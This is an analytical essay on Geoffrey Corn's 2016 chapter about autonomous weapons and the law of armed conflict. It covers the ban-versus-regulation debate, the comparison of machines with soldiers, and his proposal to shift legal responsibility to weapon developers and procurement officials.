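# Geoffrey Corn's 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons and "taking the man out of the loop"

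## The chapter, the volume and the debate they entered

Geoffrey S. Corn's *Autonomous weapons systems: managing the inevitability of "taking the man out of the loop"* (2016) is a 34-page book chapter on how the law of war should deal with machines that choose their own targets. Corn argued that such machines will probably come and that a total ban on them is unrealistic. He therefore thought the main legal check must move from the officer who uses the weapon in battle to the officials who develop and buy it. The chapter appeared in a Cambridge University Press collection by lawyers, philosophers, roboticists and sociologists, when governments had only begun to discuss whether a treaty should prohibit these weapons.

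According to his biography at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, Corn served for 21 years as an army officer, including as an intelligence officer in Panama and later as a military lawyer and prosecutor. He then spent a year as a civilian expert on the law of war. He began teaching at South Texas College of Law in Houston in 2005, was a professor there when he wrote the chapter, and later took a chair in criminal law at Texas Tech University.

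### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, a definition quoted in the law-journal article *Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*. The "loop" in Corn's title is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. *Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, an overview from a Michigan law journal, sorts weapons by the human's role in that cycle. With a human in the loop, a person directs each attack, as the crew of a Predator or Reaper drone does. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks and engages targets while an operator watches and can step in. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, work this way. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without any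 human interaction.

"Out of the loop" refers only to the individual decision to attack. People still design, test, buy and deploy the weapon, and Corn's chapter is largely about them.

Corn's definition is narrower than the Pentagon's. He describes autonomous weapons as those able to use artificial intelligence "to replicate human cognitive reasoning", and calls only these "truly autonomous". In a looser sense, he also calls the Phalanx and anti-personnel landmines autonomous, since a landmine "decides" on its own when to explode, but neither weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not under Corn's. He writes that no weapon meeting his definition was likely to be on sale to armed forces in the foreseeable future.

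Without an agreed definition, people could disagree about whether autonomous weapons existed at all. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that they did, as the title of *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) suggests. She complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons from the standpoint of the law of armed conflict, and that legal, ethical, policy and political arguments were conflated as a result. The publisher's description of the collection containing Corn's chapter, by contrast, called autonomous weapons a phenomenon "which does not yet exist".

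Whatever the definition, Corn holds the weapon to the rules that already bind soldiers. He calls these rules the law of armed conflict (LOAC). Many others call them international humanitarian law, a name whose critics, Corn explains, think it suggests that protecting people is the law's main purpose, when the law also has to leave room for fighting. Three duties matter most when a soldier, or a machine, is about to attack:

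- Distinction means attacking only lawful targets. A gunner may fire on an ammunition truck but not on the ambulance behind it.
- Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A commander may not bring down a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper.
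- Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians. A pilot with orders to hit a fuel depot beside a market should strike after the market closes, if waiting costs nothing.

The second is the hardest to imagine as software because it requires weighing lives against military gain, and the two have no common unit.

### Ban or regulate, 2012 to 2016

The public argument started with two documents published two days apart. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. *Losing Humanity* (2012), the 50-page report behind the call, was published jointly with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It argued first that machines would lack the human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians. Its second claim was that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a machine's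 unlawful killings, which would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Corn's proposal about procurement officials is, in effect, a reply to this second claim.

On 21 November the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, signed by Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) explains that the directive set policy for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Advocates of a ban had mixed views of it. In *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic credited the United States with being the first country to adopt a public policy on these weapons, and interpreted the policy as a general prohibition, with loopholes, for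 five to ten years.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* traces the debate through 2013. In April, a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May, Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, reported to the Human Rights Council and asked states to adopt national moratoria. In November, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and incendiaries, agreed to hold a meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. Crootof remarks that a ban had gone from a proposal in one group's report to the subject of a meeting of more than eighty states in little over a year. But the meetings were informal discussions rather than negotiations, and by October 2016, when the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* appeared, the states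 had held three of them and had no treaty text.

Military lawyers objected early. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, called *Losing Humanity* a "scathing critique" and took up its question of whether removing humans from the loop is lawful. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia, published an essay in 2013 subtitled "why a ban won't work and how the laws of war can". They argued that weapons become autonomous in small steps, so a ban has no obvious starting point, while the existing rules on weapons and targeting can apply at each step.

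Anderson and Waxman later described the debate as one between those who would regulate autonomous weapons under existing law and those who want a pre-emptive treaty. Corn plainly belongs to the first camp, and his chapter does not present the full case for a ban. He cites Anderson and Waxman's 2013 essay in eight footnotes and *Losing Humanity* in one. When he reports the critics' belief that these weapons pose an immense risk to humanity, he cites Anderson and Waxman rather than a critic.

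Corn's own view is that the law's targeting rules can stay as they are, but the ways of enforcing them must change. Legal review, training, command and criminal liability all rely on a human subordinate whom a superior can shape. Without that subordinate, he argues, they need to be rebuilt around somebody else.

### From working paper to chapter

The text first circulated in the summer of 2014 as a 20-page working paper on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, under the title "Autonomous Weapon Systems: Legal Consequences of 'Taking the Man Out of the Loop'". Anderson (2014) reproduced the abstract in *Readings*, a post on the national-security site Lawfare. He welcomed the draft as important, though rough, but thought the machines Corn had in mind were far beyond where the technology was heading.

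That abstract already contained the core of the argument. Corn compared the weapon to a human soldier and noted that field commanders would have little chance to influence its judgments. He concluded that more confidence was needed in the weapon before deployment than in a soldier, and he proposed "procurement responsibility" as the counterpart of a commander's liability. The abstract did not mention a ban or claim that the weapons were bound to come, but both points are prominent in the opening pages of the 2016 chapter (pp. 209–242).

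The new title reflects this. "Legal consequences" refers to what would follow for the law if we took the man out of the loop. "Managing the inevitability" presents that step as certain and leaves only the question of how to cope with it. This wording favors opponents of a ban, since there is little point in prohibiting what will happen anyway.

Yet the word "inevitability" in the title is stronger than the claims in the chapter, so rejecting it does not refute much of what Corn wrote. In the body, he calls the development and use of autonomous weapons "very likely" and gives three causes: profit, leaders' wish to avoid casualties among their own forces, and the wish to deal with threats early. In the conclusion, he calls only one thing "almost inevitable", which is that attempts to build a machine with soldier-like reasoning will gain momentum. He leaves open whether those attempts will succeed,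 and he suspects that commanders may not want such a machine because they prize subordinates who can think for themselves.

The US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which hears appeals from courts-martial, hosts a copy of the chapter on its website, apparently as a handout for its March 2022 training conference. The court's programme, *2022 Continuing Legal Education and Training Program* (2022), lists Corn as a speaker on a different subject, the international law of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The copy is evidence that military lawyers were given the chapter, but not that the court endorsed it.

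### Where Corn stands in the volume

*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues, grew out of a workshop at the European University Institute, outside Florence, on 24 and 25 April 2014, a few weeks before the first experts' meeting in Geneva. It has fifteen chapters in seven parts, the first and last of which contain only an introduction and a conclusion. Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had called for moratoria, wrote the introduction, on dignity in life and in death. Part II covers what autonomy means and how people supervise machines. Part III covers whether the weapons offend human dignity, and includes Guglielmo Tamburrini's chapter on the moral reasons for a ban.

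Corn's chapter is the last in Part IV, on "risk, transparency and legal compliance". That part also includes Pablo Kalmanovitz on judgment and liability, Sarah Knuckey on transparency between states, and Dan Saxon on the Pentagon directive. Corn's chapter fits there because its central idea concerns risk. He calls this idea compliance confidence, meaning how sure one can be, before deployment, that a soldier or a weapon will obey the law of armed conflict. He says explicitly that the acceptable risk is not zero.

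Corn's chapter could also have gone in Part VI, which covers individual criminal liability and includes chapters by Neha Jain and Hin-Yan Liu, because procurement responsibility is a theory of that kind of liability. The chapter fits less comfortably with the one after it than with the one before. The next chapter, which opens Part V, is by Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti and is subtitled "why autonomous weapons systems are unlawful".

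In the volume's conclusion, *Present futures* (2016), the editors Bhuta, Beck and Geiß begin by observing that all the contributors are writing about something that has not happened yet. They argue that such predictions always influence what people do now, because they make some futures look desirable or frightening. They also quote a warning that visions of the future can make people comfortable with a situation before it arrives. Their point is about forecasting in general, but it applies well to Corn's chapter, which has "inevitability" in its title. If enough defence ministries believe that autonomous weapons are coming regardless, each has a reason to build them first, which helps make the forecast come true. Corn would presumably answer that these weapons appeal to commanders whatever law professors predict.

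The book as a whole also drew academic reviews, among them one by the philosopher John Danaher (2017) in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*.

### The thesis

Corn's thesis is that humanitarian advocates must resist "the temptation of unrealistic autonomous weapons per se prohibitions", and military leaders must resist "the seductive effect of emerging technology". A per se prohibition outlaws a weapon as such, however well it performs. Corn makes demands of both groups deliberately, arguing that any rule about new weapons should balance military need against humanity, as the law of armed conflict itself does.

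Corn tells the advocates that if a machine could follow the law as reliably as a soldier, there would be "no normative infirmity" in letting it fight. But he says the weapon must not enter service if the technology cannot meet that standard or if nobody can verify that it does. This rule is much stricter than the title suggests. A sceptic who believes that no machine will ever weigh civilian lives properly could accept it in full and expect it to keep every such weapon out of populated areas.

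Corn's message to the generals is less well supported. He tells them that a weapon's tactical benefit is "illusory" unless it can distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, and that history has repeatedly shown lawless methods to have no military use. He cites no cases for this sweeping claim, and it is hard to square with his own account of why militaries might field a weapon before legal review is complete, which includes profit, fear of casualties and the wish to act early. Corn admits that development may outrun legal validation and calls the risk "genuine". He also proposes criminal liability for the officials who approve the weapon, which would hardly be necessary if commanders' self-interest were enough to contain that risk.

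## Why Corn rejected a ban: the soldier as an autonomous weapon

Corn's case against a ban begins with the claim that soldiers "are, and have always been, 'autonomous' weapons systems", because fighting forces them to reason for themselves. Training cannot cover every situation a soldier will face, so armies try to train his judgment and hope that he uses it well.

Soldiers sometimes break the law. In 2012 Robert Bales, a US Army staff sergeant, massacred villagers in Kandahar, and Corn cites him as an example of a defect of judgment that nobody could see until it was too late. No army can rule this out, yet nobody thinks it unlawful to send soldiers to war. Corn argues that this is because training, orders and discipline make it likely that a soldier will obey the law, and that this likelihood is enough. If so, a machine that warrants the same confidence has no inherent legal defect, and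 a ban on such machines as a class has no legal basis.

Corn's explanation is the weak step in his argument. He introduces it with "the answer seems clear" and cites nothing for it at that point. One could just as well say that the law tolerates unreliable soldiers because, until now, nobody could fight a war without them. Later in the chapter, he does offer some evidence. Since the Hague Regulations of 1899, treaties have largely limited the right to fight to members of organized forces under a responsible commander. Corn thinks the purpose is to ensure that anyone who makes decisions about killing does so under discipline.

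### The landmine and the Phalanx gun

Corn tests the idea on two weapons that already fire without a human decision, the anti-personnel landmine and the Phalanx gun. Neither can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, yet many states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans the mine, while hardly anyone objects to the gun. This difference suggests that the inability to distinguish is not itself the legal defect.

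Corn attributes the difference to where each weapon is used. A mine stays in the ground and can be set off by anyone who comes along. The Phalanx reacts to fast, low-flying objects over the sea, which are almost always missiles about to hit the ship. A captain can trust the gun even though it has no judgment, because it is unlikely to fire at the wrong target. Corn explains American policy on mines in the same way. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty but favored mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time, and restricted where its forces could lay them.

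These examples show that governments often judge a weapon by its likely results, whether or not a person picks each target. They give less support to the comparison with soldiers, since the Phalanx passes Corn's test without exercising judgment. If anything, they suggest a different policy of keeping such weapons away from civilians. Corn calls it "unrealistic" to expect international law to impose that limit. He would presumably add that the limit would be unnecessary for a machine able to recognize civilians.

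Mines are also an awkward example for Corn, who thinks bans are unrealistic, because most of the world has banned them. He says many military leaders thought mines were not worth the danger to civilians and their own troops. That judgment and the American refusal to join the ban both fit his view that armies give up only weapons they don't much value.

Not everyone agrees that mines belong in this discussion. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, classes a simple mine as automated rather than autonomous because it responds predictably to a preset trigger and selects nothing. Bolton, Nash and Moyes (2012), in a statement calling for a ban on armed robots, regard both mines and armed robots as "killing by machine", since a mine responds with force to the pressure of a foot and a robot might respond to a shape on an infrared sensor. Corn's contrast with the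 Phalanx answers this argument, because the gun also kills or destroys on a signal and few people want to ban it.

### Why Corn expected the weapons to come

Corn's forecast rests on profit, fear of casualties and the wish to deal with threats early. On casualties, he claims only that leaders believe the public won't accept losses. The paper he cites for this is titled "The Casualty-Aversion Myth", so the belief may be false, though it could still increase demand for the weapons.

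Two other pressures seem at least as strong. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) point out that the faster system wins the engagement, other things being equal, and that private companies are developing much of the technology anyway, for cars and surgery. Their example of the demand for speed is Libya in 2011, where NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. NATO asked the United States for drones. Like Corn, they oppose a ban. Despite these pressures, they expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future.

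Corn warns that if the law forbids a weapon that could have followed all its other rules, soldiers will conclude that the people who write the law don't understand war. Some, he says, will regard the law as a fiction, and others will profess loyalty to it while quietly looking for ways around it. He offers two main signs that this has begun. Major military powers have refused to join treaties on weapons such as cluster munitions, and a group of military experts protested in 2011 when an international court convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. The experts feared that the court's reasoning would set a standard no real army could meet.

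Corn admits that the concern is "highly subjective", and the evidence for it is thin. He points out that powerful states stay out of treaties they dislike and that officers complain about some judgments, but neither fact shows that a ban on one weapon makes soldiers less willing to obey the rest of the law. Corn reports no such effect from the landmine treaty, the obvious place to look for one. His warning also applies only to weapons that can comply with the law, and by his own account nobody had built one of the kind he describes.

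### Commanders who may not want them

The word "inevitability" is hard to reconcile with the last pages before Corn's conclusion. They deal with mission command, the US Army's doctrine that a commander should tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. A captain might order a lieutenant to open a road by dawn. If the lieutenant finds the bridge down, he looks for another crossing without asking permission, because he knows what the captain wants.

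This requires trust in both directions, and the doctrine's first principle is to build teams through mutual trust. Corn doubts that commanders could build such trust with a machine whose reasoning they had no part in shaping. He calls this a possible "operational Achilles heel" and says opponents of the weapons may be "pleasantly surprised" by how little enthusiasm generals show.

Corn never quite reconciles this with his forecast. Manufacturers seeking profit and politicians afraid of casualties could push for autonomous weapons even if commanders don't want them, but a better explanation is that mission command matters only for some jobs. It gives armies a reason not to want robot lieutenants but hardly any reason to refuse robot air defenses, because nobody needs to trust a gun that shoots down missiles the way they trust a lieutenant. The forecast is therefore most convincing for simpler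 weapons, which Corn's narrow definition of "truly autonomous" leaves out.

### Is the comparison with soldiers sound?

Corn says the test for when a machine may use lethal force should in theory be the same as for a soldier. In footnote 50 to that sentence, he calls the weapon "a piece of equipment", which an enemy may capture and use after changing the markings. He also dismisses combatant privilege, a lawful fighter's immunity from prosecution for killing enemy soldiers, as irrelevant.

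The footnote is sensible, but it creates a problem for the rest of the argument. Corn drew his evidence that reliability matters in law from the rules on who holds this privilege, and those rules require more than reliability. He notes elsewhere that a civilian working for an army could carry arms openly, wear a distinctive sign and obey the law of war, and would still have no right to fight, because he is not under military command. If the rules on combatants apply to machines, it is not enough for a machine to be as law-abiding as a soldier, and if they don't apply, Corn loses his best evidence for why deploying soldiers is lawful. He could reply that a machine also serves under a commander, but he insists that field commanders will have almost no influence over how it reasons.

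Crootof has examined the comparison most closely. She cites Corn only once, for the 2014 draft of his proposal on procurement officials, and aims her criticism of the soldier analogy at the debate as a whole. Her main point is that lawyers ask whether a weapon is lawful in itself, but whether a combatant is acting lawfully at a given moment. Schmitt (2013) gives the example of a rifle, which remains lawful even if someone shoots a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops.

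An autonomous weapon can therefore pass the test for a weapon, because a commander can use it where there are no civilians, but fail the test for a combatant, because it cannot itself tell who is a civilian. The choice of comparison largely determines the answer. Crootof says that both camps switch between the two as it suits them, and admits to having done so herself. Corn deserves some credit for comparing the weapon to a combatant, since he opposed a ban and the other comparison would have made his case easier.

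Crootof also doubts that "training" means the same thing for soldiers and machines. Military instructors assume that a recruit arrives with common sense and the basic morality that comes from growing up in a society, while a machine has only its code and its data. She thinks animals are in many ways a closer match for autonomous weapons. In one of her examples, the Russians trained dogs in the Second World War to carry explosives under German tanks, but practiced on their own diesel tanks. In battle the dogs ran to the tanks that smelled familiar, whereas any human recruit would have known that the instructors meant the German ones.

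Much of this is compatible with Corn's view. He agrees that a machine can't absorb a unit's culture, and he wants other safeguards for that reason. He has less of an answer to Crootof's complaint that comparing autonomous weapons to soldiers makes people picture a single robot. An autonomous weapon might be a swarm of drones, a network of sensors or a piece of malware, and it is unclear what it would mean for malware to be as reliable as an infantryman.

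*Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014) is more favourable to autonomous weapons than Corn's later chapter, for different reasons. Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva who had seen people commit many violations in real wars, was hopeful about these machines rather than sceptical. But he notes that words such as "atrocity" and "violation" don't really suit a machine, since only people can choose to disobey. He instead compares two people, and thinks it more reasonable to expect obedience from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield.

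On this view, a machine works or fails but does not obey. This undercuts Corn's comparison of weapons to soldiers but supports his practical advice to concentrate on the people who make the weapon. Corn may not need the analogy to oppose a ban. Crootof quotes Anderson and colleagues as arguing that what matters is how well the actor on the battlefield follows the law, whether it is a "who" or a "what". That argument still requires a way to compare machines with people in an attack, which Sassòli lists among the things still to be worked out.

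### Discretion and dignity

So far the argument has been about performance. Lieblich, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, calls such arguments instrumental. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether machines will spare more civilians or kill more, and better technology could settle the matter. In the chapter after Corn's in the same volume, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) try to find an objection that better technology would not remove.

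Lieblich and Benvenisti start from administrative law, the body of rules on how officials may use power over individuals. An official making a decision must normally consider the particular case and may not just apply a formula. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that this duty to exercise proper discretion applies to modern warfare, because it is also an exercise of state power against individuals. They had explained why in their 2014 working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where they noted that most wars now set a state against a non-state group, with no clear limits in space or time. On their argument, if a machine cannot exercise discretion in the legal sense, using it to kill is unlawful, however accurate it is.

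Corn doesn't discuss this argument, but it can be answered from his premises. He says that soldiers in close combat make snap decisions about who is an enemy and cannot carefully weigh military gain against civilian harm, as staff officers do when they plan an attack. If the law allows that weighing to be done at headquarters when a frightened young soldier pulls the trigger, it is hard to see why it should require more when a machine does. But this reply conflicts with Corn's pages on mission command, where he insists that good armies depend on the judgment of subordinates because nobody at headquarters can foresee what will happen.

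*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia human rights journal, sharpens the objection by opposing autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack a legitimate target but does not require them to, so a person can show mercy by holding fire, while a machine built to apply the rules perfectly might never do so.

Corn treats restraint as a question of military usefulness. An army at war may kill enemy fighters who have neither surrendered nor been disabled, without first establishing that each one is dangerous, and he sees no reason to deny machines the same authority. One justification for the rule is that a soldier who hesitates may die, which Corn concedes doesn't apply to a machine. He relies instead on the argument that constant danger keeps the enemy as a whole off balance, and says that sparing enemy fighters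 because the attacker is not human would be an "unjustified windfall". He does want the machine to be able to offer the enemy a chance to surrender when the mission calls for it. Sassòli gives more weight to the robot's lack of a survival instinct, which allows it to wait until someone has established that the target is legitimate. I think the soldier analogy harms Corn's argument most here, because it leads him to give machines a permission that developed in law partly because of human fear.

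Heyns (2013) objected on grounds of humanity in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He observed that most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes the decision to take a life. He cited the Hague requirement that combatants have a person in command over them, and the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps "the principle of humanity" in force in wartime. He warned that if people no longer make the decision, humanity may disappear from it too.

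Corn relies on the same Hague requirement, but he sees a human commander as a means of getting fighters to obey the law, so another means might do as well, whereas Heyns thinks the human presence matters in itself. Corn could add that war has never given its victims individual consideration, since an artillery crew doesn't know whom its shells will kill. A defender of dignity would answer that people at least decided to fire the shells. Corn never addresses the argument from dignity. He says that a machine that complies with the law "undermines a purely humanitarian-based demand" for a ban, but this is true only if the demand rests on compliance.

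### The forecast and the record

Ten years on, Corn looks largely right about treaties. In a 2025 survey of the field, the international lawyer Amoroso described nearly a decade of work by a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and newer debates in the UN General Assembly. The existing law of war was still the main legal framework, and proposals for new rules were still under discussion. Crootof, who wants new law, also predicted in 2018 that states were unlikely to give up these weapons.

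Corn was also right about demand, though mostly for weapons simpler than the ones he defined. By 2018, according to Crootof, more than thirty states had air and missile defenses with autonomous modes under human supervision, and Israel had fielded the Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, now calls increasingly autonomous weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. These uses resemble that of the Phalanx and don't require machines that reason like soldiers.

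Defenders of autonomous weapons cite this practice. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define the weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy them. But the practice may not last. The ICRC also warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what, while swarms and artificial intelligence put more pressure on those limits. When the weapons are used among civilians, Corn's reason for accepting the Phalanx no longer applies, and someone has to establish in advance that the machine can tell a fighter from a bystander.

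## Moving the legal check from the battlefield to development

Corn wants the people who develop and buy an autonomous weapon to establish that it can be used lawfully, because he thinks the officer who uses it will have little chance to check. With most weapons, he argues, legal review before fielding is only a first step. A reviewer can confirm that a rifle shoots straight, but the soldier decides whether to fire at a sniper or a child, and that decision usually determines whether the shot is lawful. A truly autonomous weapon would select its own targets, so most of what keeps an attack lawful would have to be built into the weapon before any commander received it.

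Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat. The soldier's new commander can only hope that the instructors trained him well. But even this soldier starts to pick up the unit's habits on the day he arrives, and his superiors can correct him. A commander could not shape the weapon in this way and would have to "take on faith" that it reasons lawfully. Corn accepts that a commander might still misuse it on purpose, as with any weapon. His concern is the commander who means to obey the law but cannot influence how the weapon follows it.

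### Three safeguards

Corn's first safeguard is to define precisely what the weapon is for. He borrows the method from army orders, which give a unit a task and a purpose, such as breaching an obstacle so that the rest of the force can advance. An autonomous weapon's task might be to find and suppress air defenses, or to attack ground forces in a populated area so that friendly troops don't have to go in. These tasks require very different abilities, and lawyers can't assess a weapon until they know which one it will do. The definition also limits where commanders may use the weapon. Corn compares this to not sending troops trained for high-intensity war on a peacekeeping mission, and he cites a news report of an inquiry that blamed poor training for abuses by American soldiers in Kosovo.

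Under Corn's proposal, each state must next set national standards of compliance and build them into procurement, so that no weapon enters service without meeting them. But he doesn't say how often a weapon may hit the wrong target or how sure the testers must be, and he treats how to validate a weapon as beyond his scope. This is the largest gap in the proposal, since the other safeguards depend on how these questions are answered.

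The third safeguard is a stronger Article 36 review. The article obliges states that have joined Additional Protocol I to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it gives hardly any guidance on how. According to Corn, very few states have a robust review program. He suspects that many buyers assumed the country that made the weapon had already checked it. The United States never joined the protocol, but began reviewing weapons two years before states adopted it. Corn would require four things of any state that plans to field autonomous weapons:

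- a formal review program, if it has none
- reviewers with a high degree of competence in the law of armed conflict
- an opportunity for those lawyers to learn in depth how the weapon's artificial intelligence works
- review and validation standards that produce high compliance confidence before fielding

The list is sensible but relies heavily on lawyers. It doesn't require engineers independent of the manufacturer to test the weapon, or specify what happens when the manufacturer changes the software.

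Software changes have since become a practical problem for Article 36. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that Article 36 covers "new" weapons without defining "new". Developers may retrain an AI system many times after its first review, and it is unclear which updates make it new, or how much military AI counts as a weapon.

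### A higher standard than for soldiers

Corn wants more confidence that an autonomous weapon will comply with the law than that a soldier will, for two reasons. First, experts can inspect software. Nobody could see what was wrong with Robert Bales until he killed, but Corn expects specialists to "debug" a weapon's artificial intelligence with far more certainty than is possible with people. Second, field commanders can't shape the weapon's behavior later, so the confidence has to be there from the start.

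Corn's second reason supports holding the machine to the standard of a well-trained soldier, but not to a higher one. A recruit finishes basic training only partly prepared, and his unit completes his training. If the machine will get no unit training, it should arrive as reliable as a soldier who has had some.

Corn's benchmark varies. He asks at one point that the weapon do at least as well as "the best-trained soldier", and at another that confidence in it be "substantially higher" than in a new soldier. On proportionality, however, he sees no reason to demand more from the weapon than from a human. He reasons that infantrymen in close combat have no time for careful weighing, so a machine that replaced them would not need to do it either, though he would welcome one that could.

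These statements are consistent if "confidence" means the strength of the evidence rather than the quality of the performance. An army could then hold the machine to the same error rate as its soldiers, but require stronger evidence that the machine meets it.

### What 1,500 clean trials would show

Suppose trained soldiers attack the wrong target in 0.2% of engagements, or one in 500 (an invented figure), and an army wants to be 95% confident that its new weapon does no worse. If the weapon makes no mistakes in testing, the army needs about 1,500 trials (3 divided by the error rate of 0.002), because a weapon that erred once in 500 engagements on average would complete 1,500 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. If the weapon makes one mistake, the army needs about 2,400 trials.

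The army could tighten this by keeping the soldiers' error rate but requiring 99% confidence, which takes about 2,300 clean trials. Or it could require a weapon ten times better than soldiers, at 95% confidence, which takes 15,000. Corn doesn't make clear which of these he is asking for.

Even weapons that err less often than soldiers would often fail the test. A weapon that errs half as often would complete 1,500 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a weapon would have to err about once in 14,000 engagements, nearly thirty times less often than the soldiers. A manufacturer would be tempted to repeat the test until the weapon passed, and the 95% confidence level would then no longer hold.

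Still, the example supports Corn up to a point. An army can run a machine through 1,500 simulated battles, which it could hardly do with every recruit, and the results apply to every copy that runs the same software. (So does any fault the testers miss.)

The 1,500 trials count only for conditions like those in the test. A clean record in open desert by day is little evidence of how the weapon will perform in a town in the rain. If an army expects to fight in twelve substantially different settings, it needs 18,000 trials, and the enemy will look for conditions outside those twelve. After a software update, the trials are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version of the weapon.

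Corn's word "debug" suits software whose rules a programmer wrote, because an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples and stores them as a large set of numbers, so if it mistakes a tractor for a tank, there is no line to correct. Engineers can add pictures of tractors and retrain it, but this may break something that used to work. Goussac and Boulanin report that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, are difficult to apply to machine learning. Developers therefore depend mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture. The systems' opacity also makes it hard to trace the source of a failure.

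So Corn's first reason still holds, but less strongly. Engineers can test a machine far more than a person, but they can't predict what it will do just by inspecting it.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Corn cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as evidence that the United States was already moving the legal check to the development stage. This was partly true, because the directive called for rigorous testing and for senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

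But Corn misstates the directive when he says it requires an autonomous weapon to be capable of judgment "analogous to that of a human" when distinction or proportionality is at stake. The 2012 text requires a design that allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon with no judgment of its own could meet that requirement if people decide carefully when and where to switch it on.

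Corn's list of requirements under this claim looks more like lecture notes than a summary of the directive, and one item ends in a question mark. Two other items weaken his reading of the directive. One allows the weapon to meet the legal requirements by being "employed only narrowly", which is a human decision, and the other calls for a design that lets people intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Earlier in the chapter, Corn describes the same policy as requiring some human involvement in the targeting loop. That description is more accurate but too strict, since the directive let officials approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

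The mistake matters because a policy that demanded humanlike judgment from machines would strongly support moving the legal check from the battlefield to development. The actual policy adds checks before weapons are fielded and also keeps the commander's judgment.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the sentence on human judgment. The main addition was that weapons using artificial intelligence must be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles and its 2022 strategy for putting them into practice. Under those principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In February 2026, Goussac and Boulanin still treated the 2023 text as current policy, but found it unclear how officials could apply it under compressed timetables. The Secretary of War had ordered the department in January 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI.

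Dan Saxon's chapter, just before Corn's in the volume, treats the directive's phrase as a standard for people. He doubts that the standard will hold up, because faster machines will leave people less and less opportunity to exercise judgment. That worry leads toward Corn's conclusion, since decisions that people have no time to make in battle have to be made earlier. Sarah Knuckey's chapter is about transparency, which she thinks the debate had neglected. Her subject exposes a weakness in Corn's scheme. Each state would set its own standards and conduct its reviews internally, so other states would have to trust an army's account of its 1,500 trials. Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos's chapter treats the uncertainty about how such weapons will behave as a risk for international law to regulate, whereas Corn leaves each state to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

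### What the field commander still decides

Anderson questioned in 2014 whether trusting a weapon without being able to check it was anything new. Commanders constantly depend on information they can't check. A pilot who fires a missile over the horizon relies on someone else's sensors, and a crew below decks fires at coordinates it has no basis to question. Everyone in a large military also relies on other people's reports. Anderson nevertheless agreed with Corn that an autonomous weapon needs a higher level of validation than a soldier. A commander can't verify the system piece by piece in the field, so the validation has to address its design.

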